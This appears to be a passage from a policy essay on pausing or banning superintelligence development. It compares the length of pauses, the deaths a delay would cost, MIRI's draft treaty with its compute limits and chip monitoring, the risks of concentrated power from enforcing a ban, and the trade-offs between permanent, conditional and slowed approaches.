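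Dai thinks the pause would probably have to last for decades. To know how to treat AIs, we may have to understand consciousness, which is notoriously hard. The economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no institution can prevent it. And to protect people from manipulation by AI, we may need a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good, so we can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. He also worries that people who build their careers on solving these problems will become attached to their own solutions and resist a pause.

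William MacAskill replied that most of the benefit of a pause comes early. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the pause's length, extending a pause from six months to a year does as much good as extending one from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. He favours slowing down once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, and especially pausing when it reaches about human level. He also thinks people can make progress without any slowdown, for instance by getting agreement that AI should follow the law.

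Dai answered that the early years may achieve little if every problem has to be solved. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

so it starts at 50%, and the remaining chance of failure halves every ten years. For a single problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second only 12.5, as MacAskill would expect. With four independent problems, the chance of solving them all is f(x)^4, which rises from 6% to 32% in the first decade and to 59% in the second. The second decade is now worth slightly more than the first. With eight problems, the third decade is worth the most.

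The disagreement therefore depends on how hard the problems are. If each of the eight started with a 90% chance of success instead of 50%, the first decade would add 23 percentage points and the second 15, and MacAskill would be right that the early years matter most. The closer someone thinks we are to solving these problems, the shorter the pause they should want.

### What a delay would cost

If superintelligence would cure the diseases people die of, a pause means more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

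The case for hurrying is strongest if superintelligence would end all deaths immediately. A ten-year delay would then mean 620 million more deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths as it caused, the delay would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that killed all 8.2 billion people by 620 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 7.6 percentage points. A one-year delay would need a reduction of about 0.76 points.

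That would be hard for a ban to achieve once alignment is solved, because the most obvious way for everyone to die is no longer possible. Misuse and war could still kill billions of people, but a dictatorship would probably leave most people alive. If living under a permanent dictatorship were half as bad as dying, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk of such a dictatorship by about 15 percentage points to be worthwhile.

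We can combine this with Dai's formula. Suppose we face all eight problems, and failing at any of them would be as bad as killing everyone alive. The best delay would then be about 50 years, because each of the first five decades adds more than 7.6 percentage points to the chance of success. If failure were half as bad, the best delay would be about 40 years. If it were a third as bad, no delay would be worth the deaths. These numbers come from a made-up curve that starts with almost no chance of success, but they show that the case for a long ban depends heavily on how bad the survivable outcomes would be.

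The break-even figure leaves out several factors that could lower it. No medicine reaches everyone at once, and if superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths during those ten years, a reduction of 3.8 points would be enough. Researchers could also keep using weaker AI to look for cures during a ban. The figure also counts only people who are alive now. If a catastrophe would also prevent 82 billion future lives, and those counted equally, a reduction of 0.7 points would justify the delay.

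Bostrom counts years instead of lives. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, people can expect to live longer by building it immediately than by never building it whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

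By the same arithmetic, it would be worth accepting a guaranteed dictatorship if the dictator cured ageing. If each year under him were a tenth as good as a year now, 1,400 of those years would be worth 140 ordinary ones, compared with the 40 we can otherwise expect. Many people would refuse that bargain, because they care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live.

In Bostrom's more realistic models, developers can wait while safety improves. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The best wait is then about eight months, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by roughly 1.9 points, but each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Because the chance of success is about 81%, this would lower each person's chance of living to benefit by about two points. If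 people discount future years by 3% annually, the best wait is 2.6 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reached a more cautious result for humanity as a whole, which could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and warned that selfish people should be willing to accept more.

The statistician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and most of what people want. He suspects the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Bostrom wrote in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that the interests of existing people are the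 correct standard, or the one he would endorse all things considered. His paper is still a serious objection to a long ban, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to lose from waiting and may have little influence over the decision.

A short pause at the right time would lead to fewer deaths than a ban. One of Dickens's readers would delay the slowdown until AI can greatly speed up work on the remaining problems. Bostrom similarly recommends moving quickly until AGI is available, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety to improve fastest in the first few months of the pause, because researchers could study the finished system instead of guessing about it. In many of his examples, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

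This advice suits alignment better than it suits the other problems. Engineers can test a finished system to find out whether it obeys its owner, but not whether its owner will hold an election next year. The company would also already have the system during the pause, and a few people could use it. Bostrom likes the idea of the leading developer using up its lead this way because the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up, but a lead of weeks or months is too short to rewrite a constitution.

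### An agreement to stop

A longer pause would require an agreement between countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

The draft agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum to train, and Grok 4 took 500 times the maximum by Epoch AI's estimate. Sanders and Casar's pause would begin only at 10^25 operations. But people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build AI for particular purposes, such as driving cars.

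Inspectors could enforce the limits by monitoring chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. To find chips already sold, governments would use company records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and spies. They would track new chips from the factory.

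The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues say they regret but consider necessary. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 operations what now takes 10^24, and would no longer need anyone's approval. A single discovery could bring as much progress as several ordinary years. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough that governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

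An executive council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, and other powerful countries could join it. Scher and colleagues think that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the two countries paused together without making anyone else stop, they might gain a couple of years. The members would therefore restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement, impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence, and disrupt the project by other means if sanctions failed.

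Scher and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their plan. It leaves the chips in existence, so a country might be able to break the agreement quickly. It also depends on advanced AI continuing to need large amounts of computing. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will to agree to any of this, and propose starting with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent.

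They are also less worried than Dickens about what happens if alignment is solved. They list economic disruption, war, misuse and extreme concentrations of power, but say that "humanity can probably survive them". Their main reason for a halt is misalignment. Although they want one of the strictest bans proposed, this suggests that they would find the case for it much weaker without the risk of losing control.

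They don't say the case would disappear, though. Later in the paper, they argue that even if someone solved alignment quickly, world leaders would probably want at least several years to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentrated power. They also warn that whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might establish permanent authoritarian rule. Humanity could survive under such rule and still lose most of what makes its future worth having, which is how Dickens defines an existential problem.

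### Who would control the ban

People who fear that a few people will control superintelligence should also worry about the few who would control a ban. Inspectors who could enter any data centre and stop research would have considerable power, and so would the governments that employ them.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse this power but think the present course is much more dangerous. They expect that a private company would otherwise build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that banning one more technology would barely change the power of the state.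 It adds that nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism and that under this ban governments couldn't build a superintelligence either.

These replies are most convincing if the ban comes soon. As long as training requires thousands of chips, inspectors can leave ordinary people alone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if chips and algorithms keep improving, people might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop in ten years. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to do so. If a ban started too late, governments might therefore have to either spy on everybody or let the ban fail.

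Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised a different objection in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by Shapira. He argues that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. If the law allows only an approved group to do this, that group has a monopoly and might become "a global governmental cartel". Wiblin reports that Ball also fears dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies come to be worth $50 trillion.

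Ball's objection works best against a ban that lasts until alignment is solved. Once it is solved, nobody has to build a superintelligence to pass a law about who may command one, give citizens shares in AI companies or ask the public what it wants. But the monopoly could come back when the ban ends. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their restrictions is a globally monitored project to develop AI. Whoever ran it might have exclusive access to the first superintelligence.

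Ball also thinks any legal definition of superintelligence would ban too much. He expects that by about 2030 AI will have largely solved mathematics and be better than any human at programming and legal reasoning, without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. Tegmark answered that the law needn't define superintelligence. A developer would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe, as drug companies do with a new medicine. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing system, not a ban, and predicted that people whose jobs or businesses were threatened would use it to block useful technology, for example through a rule that AI must not cause job losses. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment might welcome that rule, or at least a milder version of it.

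Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, also fears that limiting the best AI to trusted people could help them take power. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues for narrow restrictions aimed at dangers we can measure, and for much stronger oversight. Courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens should have powerful AI of their own, and AI monitors could read classified documents because the government could erase their memories afterwards. This is a good plan for the AI we have now, but it is less reassuring for a superintelligence, because the president would control the superintelligence and could also erase its monitor's memory.

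A ban that applies to everyone avoids Barak's problem, but one with exceptions may make it worse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that an exemption for national security could move AI development into the armed forces, where there is less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. ControlAI's draft bill would avoid this by binding the Crown. Bostrom also warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. He adds that countries might cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and that a temporary pause could become permanent.

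The power to enforce a ban would probably be easier to take back than the power that comes from owning an obedient superintelligence. Human inspectors could leak documents, resign or refuse orders, and their governments would still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The owner of an obedient superintelligence might not need anyone. A ban is therefore safer for someone who mainly fears permanent tyranny, as long as no member country secretly builds a superintelligence while the others keep to the ban.

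### Permanent, conditional or slower

Alternatives to a permanent ban include a ban that ends when certain conditions are met, and a managed slowdown. In a slowdown, governments would let companies keep improving AI but limit how fast, and might stop them for months or a few years at a critical point.

| Argument | Permanent ban | Conditional ban | Managed slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Prevents anyone from having exclusive access to superintelligence | Does the same until it ends, then depends on who may build it | Gives time to create checks, but somebody still gets there first |
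| Misuse | Denies attackers superintelligence, but denies it to defenders too | Gives defenders time to prepare | Gives defenders less time |
| Gradual disempowerment | Does little if AI that can do people's jobs stays legal | Does little, unless its conditions protect people's influence | Can slow the loss of jobs directly |
| Lock-in and lack of consent | Prevents superintelligence from causing lock-in, but makes the choice for future voters | Can require public consent | Doesn't require consent |

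A permanent ban is the best remedy for the risk of a coup, because every other remedy eventually gives somebody control of a superintelligence. But it would not prevent a coup by a president with an army of weaker but obedient machines. Misuse is the weakest justification for a permanent ban, since defences might catch up. The ban also fits badly with the argument from moral error, which is a reason for making commitments temporary. A treaty signed by most of the world would also be much harder to undo than a national law.

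Of the three options, a managed slowdown would lose the fewest lives. If the ban applies only to superintelligence, a slowdown is also the only option that directly addresses gradual disempowerment. MIRI's broader agreement would halt progress before anyone built AI that could automate AI research, so it might also save many jobs. A slowdown gives people time to retrain and governments time to tax the owners of the machines while workers can still strike. But it only delays superintelligence, which would still be built even if two thirds of the world's people decided during the slowdown that they never wanted it.

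A conditional ban can address all four arguments only if its conditions cover each of them. The *Statement on Superintelligence* addresses consent by requiring public buy-in, but it doesn't specify who may control a superintelligence, how anyone could remove them, or what would protect people's influence once their work was no longer needed. The public could fill those gaps by insisting on answers before giving its approval, or a legislature could write the answers into the law.

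Each extra condition makes it more likely that the ban will never end. If the law required a 90% chance that all eight of Dickens's problems were solved, then on Dai's curve the ban would last about 53 years. At the present death rate, 3.3 billion people would die in that time. A fairer rule might require only the solutions that people couldn't add later. A superintelligence could help improve the treatment of farm animals after it was built, as long as its operators wanted that. But citizens who had no control over those operators would have little chance of gaining control afterwards.
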